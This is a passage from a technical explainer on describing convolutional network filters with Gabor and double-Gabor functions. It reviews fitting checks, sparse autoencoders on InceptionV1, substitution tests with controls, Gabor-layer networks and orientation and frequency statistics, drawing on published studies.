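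Fitting a single Gabor function does not detect every combination of patterns. A bar-like and an edge-like Gabor function with the same envelope, orientation and frequency add up to a single Gabor function with a phase in between, so the fit has an R² of 1. Two short sets of stripes placed end to end can also look like one longer set. Any filter can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so a fit can only show whether one Gabor function is enough to describe it.

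### Separating the patterns

The simplest remedy is to subtract the first fit and fit another Gabor function to the residual. But if the patterns overlap, the first fit absorbs part of the second pattern. For the crossing bars above, with true amplitudes of 1 and 0.5, the first pass gives 1.14 and 0.46 even if every other parameter is right. Subtracting the estimate of h from the original filter and refitting g, then subtracting the new g and refitting h, gives 1.01 and 0.50.

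However, a Gabor function can fit a residual well even when the filter has only one pattern. For example, a second Gabor function can describe much of the residual left by fitting the first to a centre-surround filter. That residual would be mistaken for a second pattern with r = 0.35. Checking the rival functions first avoids this error.

One can also fit both functions at once. This takes 16 parameters, of which 12 must be found by search and 4 (an amplitude and a phase for each function) by linear regression. By the Akaike criterion, the second function justifies its eight extra parameters only if it lowers the squared error by more than 28% for a 7 × 7 filter or 12% for an 11 × 11 one. The two functions can become nearly identical with large amplitudes of opposite sign, so that their small difference fits some irregularity in a single pattern. Amplitudes far above the largest weight are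 again a sign of this problem.

A more economical choice is the double-Gabor function of Saremi, Sejnowski and Sharpee (2013), in *Double-Gabor Filters Are Independent Components of Small Translation-Invariant Image Patches*. It multiplies the Gabor function by a second cosine at right angles to the first:

```
D(x, y) = A · exp( −x′²/2σx² − y′²/2σy² ) · cos( 2πf₁x′ + φ₁ ) · cos( 2πf₂y′ + φ₂ )
```

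The double-Gabor function has ten parameters. Because 2 · cos α · cos β = cos(α + β) + cos(α − β), it equals the sum of two Gabor functions that share an envelope. Each has amplitude A/2 and frequency √(f₁² + f₂²), and their orientations are θ + arctan(f₂/f₁) and θ − arctan(f₂/f₁). As Saremi and colleagues point out, only a small class of sums of two Gabor functions has this form. The two amplitudes are always equal, so the function suits the r = 1 row of the table but cannot describe a strong pattern with a weaker one on top. Turning its axes by 90° and swapping the two cosines gives the same picture, so θ only needs to cover a range of 90°.

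Saremi and colleagues derived their filters from 21 × 21 patches of natural photographs rather than from a trained network. They used independent component analysis, a method for finding linear filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. With randomly chosen patches, 404 of the 441 filters met their criterion for a Gabor fit, an adjusted R² above 0.98. When they kept only patches whose brightness was balanced around the middle, which favoured even textures such as grass, 250 filters were best described by a Gabor function and 144 by a double-Gabor function, while 47 met the criterion for neither.

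Saremi and colleagues chose whichever of the two functions had the higher adjusted R², a version of R² that penalizes extra parameters. With 441 weights the penalty is small, and the two extra parameters raise adjusted R² if they reduce the squared error by more than about 0.5%. They acknowledge that a slightly different boundary would reclassify the borderline filters, but they found few of these, and many of the double-Gabor filters lay far from the boundary.

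A filter described by two Gabor functions does not necessarily detect two features. The analysis returned each double-Gabor filter as a single component, and a plaid texture is arguably one pattern even though its formula has two parts. When Saremi and colleagues applied such a filter to photographs, it picked out diagonal edges in one photograph and a texture in another.

### Does the second pattern recur?

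Retraining the network from different random weights is another way to check a suspected second pattern h. If h appears in other runs on its own, or combined with a pattern other than g, it is more likely to be a real component than an accident of one fit. The comparison should allow for small shifts, because a convolutional network can learn the same pattern at a slightly different position within a filter.

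In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starts, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and correlated the units' responses to the ImageNet validation images. Many first-layer units had near-perfect counterparts in another network, but 17% had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, and the worst-matched unit's highest correlation was about 0.3. The first layers were still among the most alike, as the share without such a counterpart rose to 37% in the second layer and 92% in the fourth.

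A pattern with no counterpart in another network is not necessarily accidental. Li and colleagues also predicted each first-layer unit from a weighted sum of units in another network, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly good prediction. They concluded that small groups of units in different networks cover the same set of patterns but divide the patterns differently among their units. A filter g + 0.4h in one run might therefore correspond to two filters in another, neither of which looks quite like g or h.

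One could therefore test whether h is a weighted sum of the other run's filters, but this test is too easy to pass without a control. The 96 filters of an AlexNet-sized layer have 363 weights each, so their weighted sums can reproduce 96/363, or 26%, of the squared weights of a random pattern. The figure for a random smooth pattern would usually be much higher, because the trained filters are smooth too. The weighted sums should reproduce the suspected component clearly better than they reproduce Gabor functions of similar frequency that do not appear in the filter.

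### Different patterns in different colours

The singular value decomposition described earlier shows when one spatial pattern and one colour direction are not enough. But the patterns it returns are not necessarily the ones that an observer would name. Let V be a broad vertical edge and H a horizontal edge of equal strength, and take a filter with V in red, H in blue and nothing in green. Its two singular values are equal, and

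```
V · red + H · blue  =  ½ (V + H) · (red + blue)  +  ½ (V − H) · (red − blue)
```

For broad edges, the sum and difference of a vertical edge V and a horizontal edge H are both diagonal edges. The filter can therefore equally be described as a diagonal edge in red and blue together, plus an opposite diagonal edge that compares red with blue. When V and H are equally strong, the decomposition may return either description or something in between. When one is stronger, the result is unique, but only because the decomposition requires the patterns and the colour directions to be orthogonal, which training does not.

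In most photographs, red and blue rise and fall together, so the difference between them is small and the (V + H) term produces most of the response. This is a reason to prefer the description that contains that term. On grey images, the filter is purely a diagonal-edge filter. A fit to brightness alone would match this diagonal edge with an R² near 1, although the brightness pattern holds only a third of the filter's squared weights. Fitting red and blue separately would give two clean edges at right angles. Both fits are valid, but the first leaves out the colour differences and the second doesn't show the diagonal edge.

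### One clean pattern with several uses

The weights of later layers determine whether they use a unit for one purpose or several, and can also cancel one of the patterns in a mixed filter. Suppose one filter is g + 0.4h and another is h. A second-layer unit that subtracts 0.4 times the second filter's response from the first filter's response will respond only to g, as long as both responses are above the threshold.

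Hamblin and colleagues saw this kind of cancellation in toy networks that learned to compute the absolute values of six numbers. An exact solution takes twelve hidden units, two for each number. When the networks had only ten, eight or six, the numbers had to share units. Each input then excited outputs unrelated to it, but also inhibited them, which kept them from responding.

It is also debatable whether having several uses makes a unit polysemantic. A vertical edge that helps detect both fence posts and fur may be one feature with two uses, and almost every first-layer unit contributes to many later units. The term seems more appropriate if later layers must use other units to tell the two uses apart.

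### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder looks for features in the outputs of a whole layer instead of in one filter's weights. At each image position, InceptionV1's first layer produces 64 numbers, which form a vector x. The autoencoder learns to approximate it as

```
x ≈ b + f₁(x) · d₁ + f₂(x) · d₂ + …
```

Each d is a fixed direction, a list of 64 numbers, and each f(x) measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. There can be more features than units, but training penalizes the sum of the f values, with weight λ, so that only a few features are active at once. If the layer stores many rarely active features in superposition, this method may recover them.

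In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained such autoencoders on the network's first five layers. For each ImageNet training image, Gorton sampled outputs from ten positions, favouring positions with large outputs because most positions, such as those in the background, produce small ones. Each autoencoder processed about 5 billion vectors during training.

| Layer | Penalty λ | Features per unit |
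|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0000001 | 2 |
| Second and third | 0.000005 | 4 |
| Fourth and fifth | 0.0000035 | 8 |

The first layer's autoencoder had 128 features for 64 units. Its penalty was 50 times smaller than those in the next two layers, but the penalties are hard to compare because the layers' outputs differ in size.

Gorton shows one feature from each of the five layers, along with photographs that activate it to different degrees, a synthetic image that activates it strongly, and the most similar single unit. Gorton judges all five features quite interpretable, and the corresponding units vaguely related or polysemantic to varying extents. The single first-layer example is not enough to tell how many of the 64 filters are mixed.

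The more informative example is unit 44 of the second layer, which Olah and colleagues could not place in any of their families. Gorton's autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast, and complex Gabor patterns (stripes at any of several positions). A second-layer unit combines first-layer outputs that have already passed a threshold, so it can respond to several patterns without responding most strongly to their sum. The split is therefore not evidence that first-layer filters combine several patterns.

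An example from the fifth layer shows how much the result can depend on the penalty. One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder found a feature for each curve and a third for both together, which Gorton suspected was an error. In two more autoencoders with heavier penalties, the combined feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger. Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and says its examples seem representative but are not a systematic test.

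It would be fairly easy to test the first layer systematically. Each feature's strength is a weighted sum of the 64 filters' outputs, followed by a threshold. Wherever the outputs that matter are positive, this is the same as applying the weighted sum of the 64 filters to the pixels as one new filter. One could fit Gabor functions to these new filters and check whether the fits are better than those for the original filters. Noise and shuffled weights would again serve as controls.

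### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly looked at deeper layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied a later block of InceptionV1, using sparse autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. Many features in that block respond to animals in particular poses or to parts of their bodies.

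A list of separate features may not be the right description. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Given 4, 8 and 24 features, the autoencoders divided the circle into progressively shorter arcs. Edge direction also forms a circle, so the second-layer unit's "brightness gradients of various orientations" might be one continuous feature cut into pieces. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as edges in photographs vary in contrast, extra features stopped helping after roughly two per dimension. In the fifth layer of InceptionV1, Michaud and colleagues found that a meaningful fraction of 7,680 features had a near-identical neighbour, though these may just be duplicates.

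Bereska and colleagues found a related problem when the penalty was too light. In small networks trained on an artificial task, the estimated number of features levelled off as the autoencoder grew if the penalty was at least 0.1, but kept rising at 0.01 because the autoencoder split single features into spurious parts. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun replace single directions with groups of directions and report that most concepts in the vision models they studied need more than one dimension.

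Autoencoders also reproduce a layer's outputs only approximately. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead splits a unit into several that each respond to one concept, but according to Bağcı and colleagues it needs labelled images. Their own method, which needs no labels, takes the images that activate a unit most, groups them by which inputs contributed to the response, and divides the unit's incoming weights into subunits based on these groups. The subunits' responses add up exactly to the original unit's response. Across repeated runs on DINOv2, a large image model, the subunits were 92% similar, compared with 87% for an autoencoder designed to be stable.

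Bağcı and colleagues limit the method to linear layers and 1 × 1 convolutions. InceptionV1's second layer is a 1 × 1 convolution, so the method could be tried on unit 44. Extending it to first-layer filters would help only in some cases. Each subunit receives between none and all of each original weight, so its weights never have the opposite sign to the originals. The method could therefore separate an edge on the left of a filter from a spot on the right, but not two crossing sets of stripes, because these have opposite signs at many of the same pixels.

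## Replacing filters with their fits to test the description

To test directly whether a fit keeps what the rest of the network uses, we can replace the learned filter with the fitted function and see what changes. R² is not enough to determine this because it counts every error in the weights equally, while some errors affect the later layers far more than others.

### How a small residual can matter

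The earlier point about a faint tint applies to any coarse residual, because power in photographs falls roughly with the square of the spatial frequency. Suppose a filter has stripes at f = 0.25, and the fit leaves out a gradient at about f = 0.05 that holds 4% of the squared weights. R² is then 0.96, but the images have about 25 times as much power at the lower frequency, so the fit misses about half of the variance of the response.

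Later layers can also magnify a residual by subtracting similar filters. For example, a second-layer unit might respond to the difference between two filters that have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and whose squared weights each sum to 1. The squared weights of the difference sum to only 2 − 2 · 0.95 = 0.1. If each fit leaves out 2% of its filter's squared weights and the two residuals are unrelated, the squared error in the difference is 0.04, which is 40% of the total. Two fits with an R² of 0.98 can therefore describe the second-layer unit's computation poorly, at least while both filters' responses are above the threshold. The error cancels if the two filters have the same residual.

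### The substitution test

The test has three steps:

1. Fit every first-layer filter and convert the fits back to the network's own weights, undoing any rescaling done for preprocessing or batch normalisation.
2. Put the fits in place of the filters and leave every other number alone. This includes the constants b and the means and standard deviations stored for batch normalisation, which many programs update automatically unless one switches them to evaluation mode.
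3. Run the original and the altered network on the same images, which neither has seen in training, and compare them.

A colour filter goes through two approximations. The first keeps only one spatial pattern and one colour direction, and the second replaces that pattern with a Gabor function. Running the test after each step shows which approximation harms the network's performance.

Comparing only accuracy before and after the replacement can miss many changed predictions. Suppose that among 10,000 test images, 400 go from right to wrong, 300 from wrong to right, and 200 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, although 9% of the predictions have changed. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, call the share of changed predictions the flip rate. They use it for images that an attacker has altered, but it works equally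 well for altered filters. The first two counts also give the sampling error of the accuracy difference, which is about √(400 + 300)/10,000, or 0.26 percentage points.

Accuracy can also hold up because the task is easy or because other filters carry the same information. Second-layer activity is a stricter measure. If z is a second-layer unit's value before its threshold and z′ is its value after the substitution, then

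```
D = Σ (z′ − z)² / Σ (z − z̄)²
```

with the sums running over images and positions. D is 0 if nothing has changed, and 1 if the altered network predicts the unit's activity no better than its mean z̄ would. A high D with few changed predictions suggests that the fits lose something real that later layers can do without.

### Controls

A drop of 5 points means little without knowing how far accuracy falls when the replacements have nothing to do with Gabor functions. The basic control is a bank of random patterns, as large as the Gabor bank, from which one picks the nearest entry to each filter by the same rule. The banks must be equally large because a larger one offers more chances of a close match. With 1,000 patterns of independent random weights, the best entry typically has these cosine similarities with a one-channel filter, whatever the filter looks like:

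| Size of filter | Best cosine similarity | Share of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.86 | 74% |
| 7 × 7 | 0.44 | 19% |
| 11 × 11 | 0.29 | 8% |

The random bank is therefore a strong baseline for 3 × 3 filters, but for 11 × 11 filters it performs so poorly that almost any smooth pattern would do better.

A better control for larger filters is to keep the learned filters and add to each one the residual from another filter's fit, scaled to the size of its own residual. If this does as much damage as replacing the filters with their fits, the network is simply sensitive to errors of that size. If it does less, the fits leave out something the network was using. Residuals from other filters are better than white noise because white noise is mostly fine detail, which has little effect on a filter's response to photographs.

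It also helps to replace one class of filter at a time, such as the striped filters or the colour-contrast ones. The drop in accuracy from each replacement needs to be compared with the drop from removing the same filters. If setting the colour-contrast filters to zero lowers accuracy by 10 points and replacing them with Gabor fits lowers it by 9, the fits preserve almost none of what these filters contribute. If removing the striped filters lowers accuracy by 20 points and replacing them lowers it by 1, the fits preserve nearly all of their contribution. The drops for separate classes need not add up to the drop from replacing the whole layer, because later layers may still work when one of two classes is missing, but not when both are.

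### Substitutions in trained networks

Filus, Domańska and Klamka (2024) built *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks via measuring similarity of their first-layer filters* around this kind of replacement. Their code, the iitis repository described earlier, swaps each first-layer filter of a pretrained colour network for its nearest entry in a Gabor bank, and can also generate a random bank of the same size as a baseline. They measured accuracy on Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and images from a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are greyscale, so tests on them cannot detect damage to how a filter compares colours.

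The most informative accuracy figures are for depthwise kernels rather than first-layer filters. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) replaced every 7 × 7 depthwise kernel in several trained networks with a scaled and shifted copy of one of eight patterns, without any retraining. ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.1% for the smallest ConvNeXt V2 they tested, and from 86.3% to 82.8% for the largest, which has 49,632 kernels. With eight random patterns, accuracy was about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

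The random control makes the eight patterns look better than it should. The automated search described earlier selected them for the accuracy they preserved in the "Tiny" version of ConvNeXt V2, and a fair control would run the same search on random patterns. Babaiee and colleagues also tried ten patterns spaced evenly along their autoencoder's range, which look like typical learned kernels. With these, the Tiny network scored only 1.0%, so the choice of patterns evidently matters a great deal, even among those that look like learned kernels. But selection does not fully explain the eight patterns' success, because they also worked in HorNet, which has a different design and was not used in the search. HorNet's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.0%.

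These eight patterns are still tables of learned numbers. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* went a step further and replaced them with the Gaussian formulas described earlier. Together, the two papers separate the cost of using few patterns from the cost of using formulas, all in the Tiny network:

| Depthwise kernels | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy after training the rest of the network around them |
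|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.8–83.0% | 82.8% |
| Eight patterns taken from learned kernels | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Eight formulas | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Eight random patterns | 0.1% | not tested |

Reducing thousands of kernels to eight patterns lowers accuracy by about 6 points, and turning the patterns into formulas lowers it by another 11. After training, the difference between patterns and formulas shrinks to 0.15 points. The later layers adapt to the kernels' output, so accuracy after training is very weak evidence of how well the formulas described the original kernels.

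Lindeberg and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing the widths in the formulas. Without retraining, accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 65.7%. The best method matched how far each pattern's weights spread from its centre. Least squares gave 63.8% with one width per pattern and 62.3% with two, even though two widths fit the eight patterns at least as closely in squared error. This is direct evidence that a smaller residual does not guarantee a better substitute, although the errors here accumulate over many layers and a first-layer substitution might behave more predictably.

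For Gabor functions in a first layer, the best-known accuracy figures are those of Imamura and Arizumi. After fitting the enlarged 7 × 7 filters of two networks, they trained the networks again on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Stage | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first training | 93.23 ± 0.13% | 90.80 ± 0.07% |
| Trained again without fitting | 93.30 ± 0.13% | 91.48 ± 0.10% |
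| Fitted, then trained again with free weights | 93.39 ± 0.08% | 91.41 ± 0.08% |
| Fitted, then trained again as Gabor functions | 93.11 ± 0.08% | 91.42 ± 0.10% |

Imamura and Arizumi conclude that fitting does not degrade accuracy, but they don't report the accuracy immediately after the fit, which is needed for the substitution test. The fits could have ruined the network's accuracy before the second round of training restored it. In ResNet-20, retraining without any fitting raised accuracy by 0.68 points, more than any difference between the last three rows.

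By the end of training, the Gabor functions also no longer matched the fits, because many had faded to nothing and some had changed shape. Imamura and Arizumi could then delete 79% of VGG-16's first-layer filters while losing no more than 0.2 points, compared with 49% after training with free weights. A layer that needs so few of its filters is a new solution to the task rather than a description of the old layer. Weights that started from the fits and were free to change moved very little, which is better evidence for the fits. It is still weak evidence, because small changes in the weights can matter and the later layers were adapting at the same time.

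### Networks with Gabor filters built in

Many researchers build Gabor functions into a network before training it. This tests whether Gabor functions are good enough for a task, not whether they describe the filters the network would otherwise learn. A network with built-in Gabor functions can do well even if unconstrained training would have produced blobs. It can also do badly when Gabor functions describe the learned filters perfectly, because training has to find θ, f and the other parameters by gradient descent, which can get stuck in a local minimum, as a fit can.

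*GaborNet* and the layers of Pérez and colleagues adjust the parameters during training. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sarwar, Panda and Roy, 2017) instead uses six fixed 5 × 5 functions that differ only in orientation.

| Source | Images | Ordinary filters | Gabor functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GaborNet*, AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.7% | 56.0% |
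| *GaborNet*, smaller network | Dogs vs Cats | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| *GaborNet*, smaller network | AffectNet (faces) | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| Pérez and colleagues, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Pérez and colleagues, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 67.5% | 64.5% |
| Sarwar and colleagues, small network | MNIST | 99.1% | 98.5% |

On ImageNet, the Gabor version of AlexNet was ahead by about 2 points after 25 epochs but slightly behind by the end. This may be because ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs are enough to learn good filters from scratch, while the 25,000 images of Dogs vs Cats are too few. *GaborNet* suggests instead that built-in Gabor functions don't help when the images contain fewer Gabor-like features, but this seems less likely because AlexNet learned its striped filters from ImageNet.

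Results with the eight fixed patterns of Babaiee and colleagues fit this explanation. In a small ConvNeXt, freezing the kernels to these patterns raised accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% with 2,040 training photographs of flowers, and from 36.3% to 66.4% with 3,680 photographs of pets. The gain was 2.7 points with 5,000 images from another dataset, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The patterns came from networks trained on ImageNet, so part of the gain on small datasets may come from what those networks learned there.

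When Sarwar and colleagues fixed the filters in both convolutional layers as Gabor functions, accuracy on MNIST fell by 5.85 points, nearly ten times as much as when they fixed only the first layer. Gabor functions that suffice in the first layer may therefore not suffice in the second. But their first-layer result lacks a control with fixed random filters. Other researchers have fixed random filters and trained only the later layers with little or no loss in accuracy, so a good score with fixed Gabor functions may not depend on their shape.

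### Robustness and models of V1

Pérez and colleagues were mainly interested in adversarial attacks. When an attacker could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 of 255 levels, replacing the first three layers of VGG-16 with Gabor layers raised accuracy from 23.6% to 30.1%. But AlexNet on CIFAR-100 did slightly worse with Gabor layers under the weakest attack, at 14.8% instead of 15.1%.

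The gain may not come from the stripes. Pérez and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much a Gabor filter of fixed amplitude can amplify a change in the image. The limit falls as the envelope gets narrower and is lowest when the filter shrinks to a single point, which has no orientation. Rewarding narrow envelopes during training raised accuracy under the same attack a little further, to 30.7%. Comparing Gabor layers with layers of equally narrow Gaussian blobs would show how much the stripes add.

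VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a fixed model of V1 in front of an ordinary network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes its design. The model draws the parameters of its Gabor functions at random from the orientations, frequencies and sizes that neuroscientists have measured in V1. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, and the other half imitate complex cells, which respond to stripes regardless of their phase. The model then adds noise. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that this noise imitates the variability of real neurons, whose spike counts have a variance about equal to their mean. Any advantage of the full VOneNet could therefore come from the filters, the complex cells or the noise.

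*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) kept the Gabor functions and changed only the distribution of their parameters. Drawing the parameters uniformly instead of from the V1 measurements lowered robustness to corrupted images by a relative 8.72% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Robustness therefore depends on which Gabor functions a layer contains.

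### Recent uses

Later work mostly uses Gabor functions as an aid to small networks or for images with obvious stripes. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, filtered grey photographs with Gabor functions at four orientations, separated the positive and negative responses, and fed the result to three standard networks. The networks learned to recognise ten objects photographed from one distance and were then tested at three others. Filters of two sizes helped all three networks, but the results with a single size and phase were mixed:

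| Network | No Gabor filters | One size, one phase | Two sizes, a different phase for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.4% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| ResNet18 | 92.1% | 88.2% | 94.4% |

The baseline was unfiltered images, so some of the gain could come from separating positive from negative responses. Putting random filters through the same steps would test this.

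*UnCageNet* (2025) uses Gabor functions to find the bars of a cage in videos of animals. The Gabor filters share trainable values for the two envelope widths and the wavelength, and they produce two orientation channels. The network's learned first layer takes these channels as input along with red, green and blue, so the Gabor functions supplement the learned filters instead of replacing them.

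## Reading a layer from its orientations, frequencies and phases

Once a fit has passed the checks on its residual and on the uncertainty of each parameter, its θ, f and φ predict how the filter responds to untested patterns. They are also useful for interpreting the filter's connections to later units.

### The tuning curve

Take a grating (stripes of one frequency that fill the whole patch) with the filter's own frequency f. Turn it by an angle Δ away from θ, and slide it to the position where the response is largest. As a share of the response at Δ = 0, this response is about

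```
R(Δ) = exp( −2π²f² · [ σx²(1 − cos Δ)² + σy² sin²Δ ] )
```

For the earlier AlexNet-sized example (f = 1/8, σx = σy = 2.5), R is 60% at 30° and 32% at 45°. Doubling σy cuts the response at 30° to 14%. The example filter's response falls to half its maximum at 35° to either side, for a total width of 70°. Movellan's approximation gave 62° because it implies a grating that gets slightly finer as it turns.

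With filters this broad, it doesn't take many to cover all angles. Three orientations 60° apart are enough for every grating of the right frequency to produce at least 60% of the maximum response somewhere. Bertoni and colleagues describe the orientations of their 48 selected filters as quite evenly sampled, and suggest that this lets the network detect small differences in orientation. They judged the evenness by eye. A simple number for it is

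```
C = average of cos 4θ over the n filters
```

C is 1 if every filter is horizontal or vertical, −1 if every filter is diagonal, and 0 if the angles are evenly spread. If the orientations are random, C has a standard deviation of 1/√(2n), or 0.10 for 48 filters, so a value of 0.05 would be consistent with chance and a value of 0.4 would indicate a clear excess of horizontal and vertical filters.

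### Horizontal and vertical filters

Horizontal and vertical edges are the most common in photographs, so a network might learn more filters for them. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, tested whether the training images produce such a bias. They trained four copies of VGG-16 on upright ImageNet images, four on images rotated by 22.5° and four on images rotated by 45°. A circular mask removed the horizontal and vertical borders of every image. They tested the networks on photographs filtered to contain a single orientation, in steps of 1°. For each layer, they measured how well the units distinguished neighbouring orientations using Fisher information (the squared slope of each unit's tuning curve divided by the variance of its responses, summed over the layer). In the middle and deep layers, the orientations that the network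 distinguished best shifted with the rotation of the training images.

Using filtered photographs, Henderson and Serences found that the Fisher information of the first layer in a pretrained VGG-16 was about the same at every orientation. But when they used gratings of 0.25 cycles per pixel instead, a relatively large share of first-layer units responded most to 0° or 90°. They suggest that the photographs contained mostly low frequencies, to which the layer's small 3 × 3 filters are not very sensitive. A histogram of fitted θ values would not depend on the test images, but these filters are too small for a full Gabor fit.

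The number of filters at an orientation also does not measure the layer's sensitivity to small changes around that orientation. A tuning curve is flat at its peak, so a filter with θ = 0° responds almost equally to 0° and 1°. The example filter's curve is steepest about 28° from its peak. If all responses are equally variable, extra horizontal and vertical filters of this width would mostly improve sensitivity around the diagonals, between about 30° and 60°. In deep layers of VGG-16, where many units have much narrower tuning, the peaks in sensitivity were only about 5° from horizontal and vertical.

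In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that VGG-16, ResNet-18 and vision transformers were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, and again the effect was stronger in deeper layers. It was absent when these networks had random weights, and shuffling the trained weights destroyed it. Training on images rotated by 45° only partly rotated the pattern, leaving some extra sensitivity near horizontal and vertical. Benjamin and colleagues traced a part of the effect that doesn't depend on learning to pooling over overlapping neighbourhoods, as in AlexNet, because such pooling samples the image on a rectangular grid. The pattern rotated more completely in Henderson and Serences's experiment, perhaps because VGG-16's pooling neighbourhoods don't overlap and because of the circular mask.

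An excess of horizontal and vertical filters can therefore come from the images, the architecture or both. Retraining on rotated images separates the two causes, since only the part of the excess that comes from the images should rotate with them.

Benjamin and colleagues also explain why networks are more sensitive to common features even when they have spare capacity. They analysed a linear network that learns to reproduce patches of photographs. A perfect solution exists and treats all patterns equally, but gradient descent learns each pattern at a rate proportional to its standard deviation in the images. Whenever training stops, the network is more sensitive to the patterns that vary most. These are also the coarsest, so by the same argument fine-striped filters should appear late in training. The analysis covers only linear networks, but they also tested the link between image statistics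 and colour sensitivity in ResNet-18. When they shifted every hue in the training images by 90°, the hues to which the network was most sensitive shifted accordingly.

### Frequency and bandwidth

Multiplying f by the width in pixels of the image the network receives gives cycles per image. A filter with f = 0.25 responds best to 56 cycles across a 224-pixel ImageNet image and 8 across a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. If a program first halves the width and height of a photograph, the filter responds to stripes that are twice as wide in the original.

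A filter also responds to frequencies around f. Its response falls to half at f − 0.187/σx and f + 0.187/σx, and the distance between these limits in octaves is the bandwidth:

```
B = log2 [ (σx f + 0.187) / (σx f − 0.187) ]
```

In the example, σx f is 0.31, so the filter passes frequencies from 0.05 to 0.20 cycles per pixel, a bandwidth of 2 octaves. A one-octave bandwidth requires σx f = 0.56, so σx is 0.56 wavelengths and a little over two cycles fit under the envelope. Gao and colleagues report an average of 1.13 octaves for their learned filters, which corresponds to a σx of about half a wavelength. Some researchers measure bandwidth at half power instead of half amplitude. This changes the constant from 0.187 to 0.133 and reduces the σx of a one-octave filter to 0.40 wavelengths, so bandwidths from different sources are comparable only under the same definition.

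If few cycles fit under the envelope, the grating that produces the largest response can have a different frequency from f. A narrow envelope widens the two lobes of the filter's Fourier transform, at f and −f, so that they overlap around zero. In a bar-shaped filter (φ = 0°) the overlapping parts add up, which pulls the peak towards zero. In an edge-shaped one (φ = 90°) they cancel, which pushes it away. The best frequency F satisfies

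```
bar:    F = f · tanh( 4π²σx² f F )
edge:   F = f · coth( 4π²σx² f F )
```

| σx f | Cycles under the envelope | Best grating for a bar | Best grating for an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.25 | 1.00 f | 1.00 f |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.98 f | 1.01 f |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.88 f | 1.07 f |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | None (uniform brightness is best) | 1.70 f |

A bar-shaped filter responds most to uniform brightness once σx f falls below 1/(2π), or about 0.16. For filters with less than about one cycle, it is better to report F, the frequency of the best grating, than f. The weights of such a filter barely constrain f, but parameter sets that produce the same weights also have the same F.

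### Phase and sign

As a grating with the filter's frequency and orientation slides across the patch, the response varies as R · cos α, where R is now the largest response and α is the grating's distance from its best position, in degrees of a cycle. A second filter that differs only by 90° in phase gives R · sin α, and the two form a quadrature pair. The sum of their squared responses is R² wherever the grating lies, and the ratio of their responses gives the grating's position.

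Gao and colleagues found such pairs in their model of moving images, which has 40 groups of two filters. The two filters in a group tended to have the same fitted f and θ, and most pairs differed in phase by about 90°. This follows naturally from the model's design. For each displacement of the image, the model learns a matrix that has to turn a group's two responses before the displacement into its responses after it. For a quadrature pair, this matrix is a simple rotation. The result doesn't show that an ordinary classifier, which has no such groups, would learn quadrature pairs.

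Once a threshold removes negative responses, a filter with a phase of 0° detects light bars and its negative, with a phase of 180°, detects dark ones. Adding up the thresholded responses of different sets of filters, with R = 1, gives the following ranges as a grating moves:

| Phases in the set | Range of the summed response | Positions without a response |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 to 1 | Half |
| 0° and 90° | 0 to 1.41 | A quarter |
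| 0° and 180° | 0 to 1 | Two isolated points per cycle |
| 0°, 90°, 180° and −90° | 1 to 1.41 | None |

In InceptionV1 and other vision models, Gabor-like filters almost always come in pairs of opposite sign. Two filters form such a pair if their cosine similarity is near −1. A layer of 64 filters made up entirely of such pairs would have only 32 different patterns.

Researchers sometimes fold phase into the range from 0° to 90°, as Gao and colleagues did for their histogram. The phases 30°, −30°, 150° and −150° then all become 30°, although they belong to a filter, its mirror image and the negatives of both. Folding loses little information in Gao and colleagues' model, which has no threshold after the filters. In a layer with a threshold, it merges filters that respond to different patches and hides pairs of filters with opposite signs. Folded phases are still enough to tell whether filters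 tend to be symmetric or antisymmetric.

### Complex Gabor units

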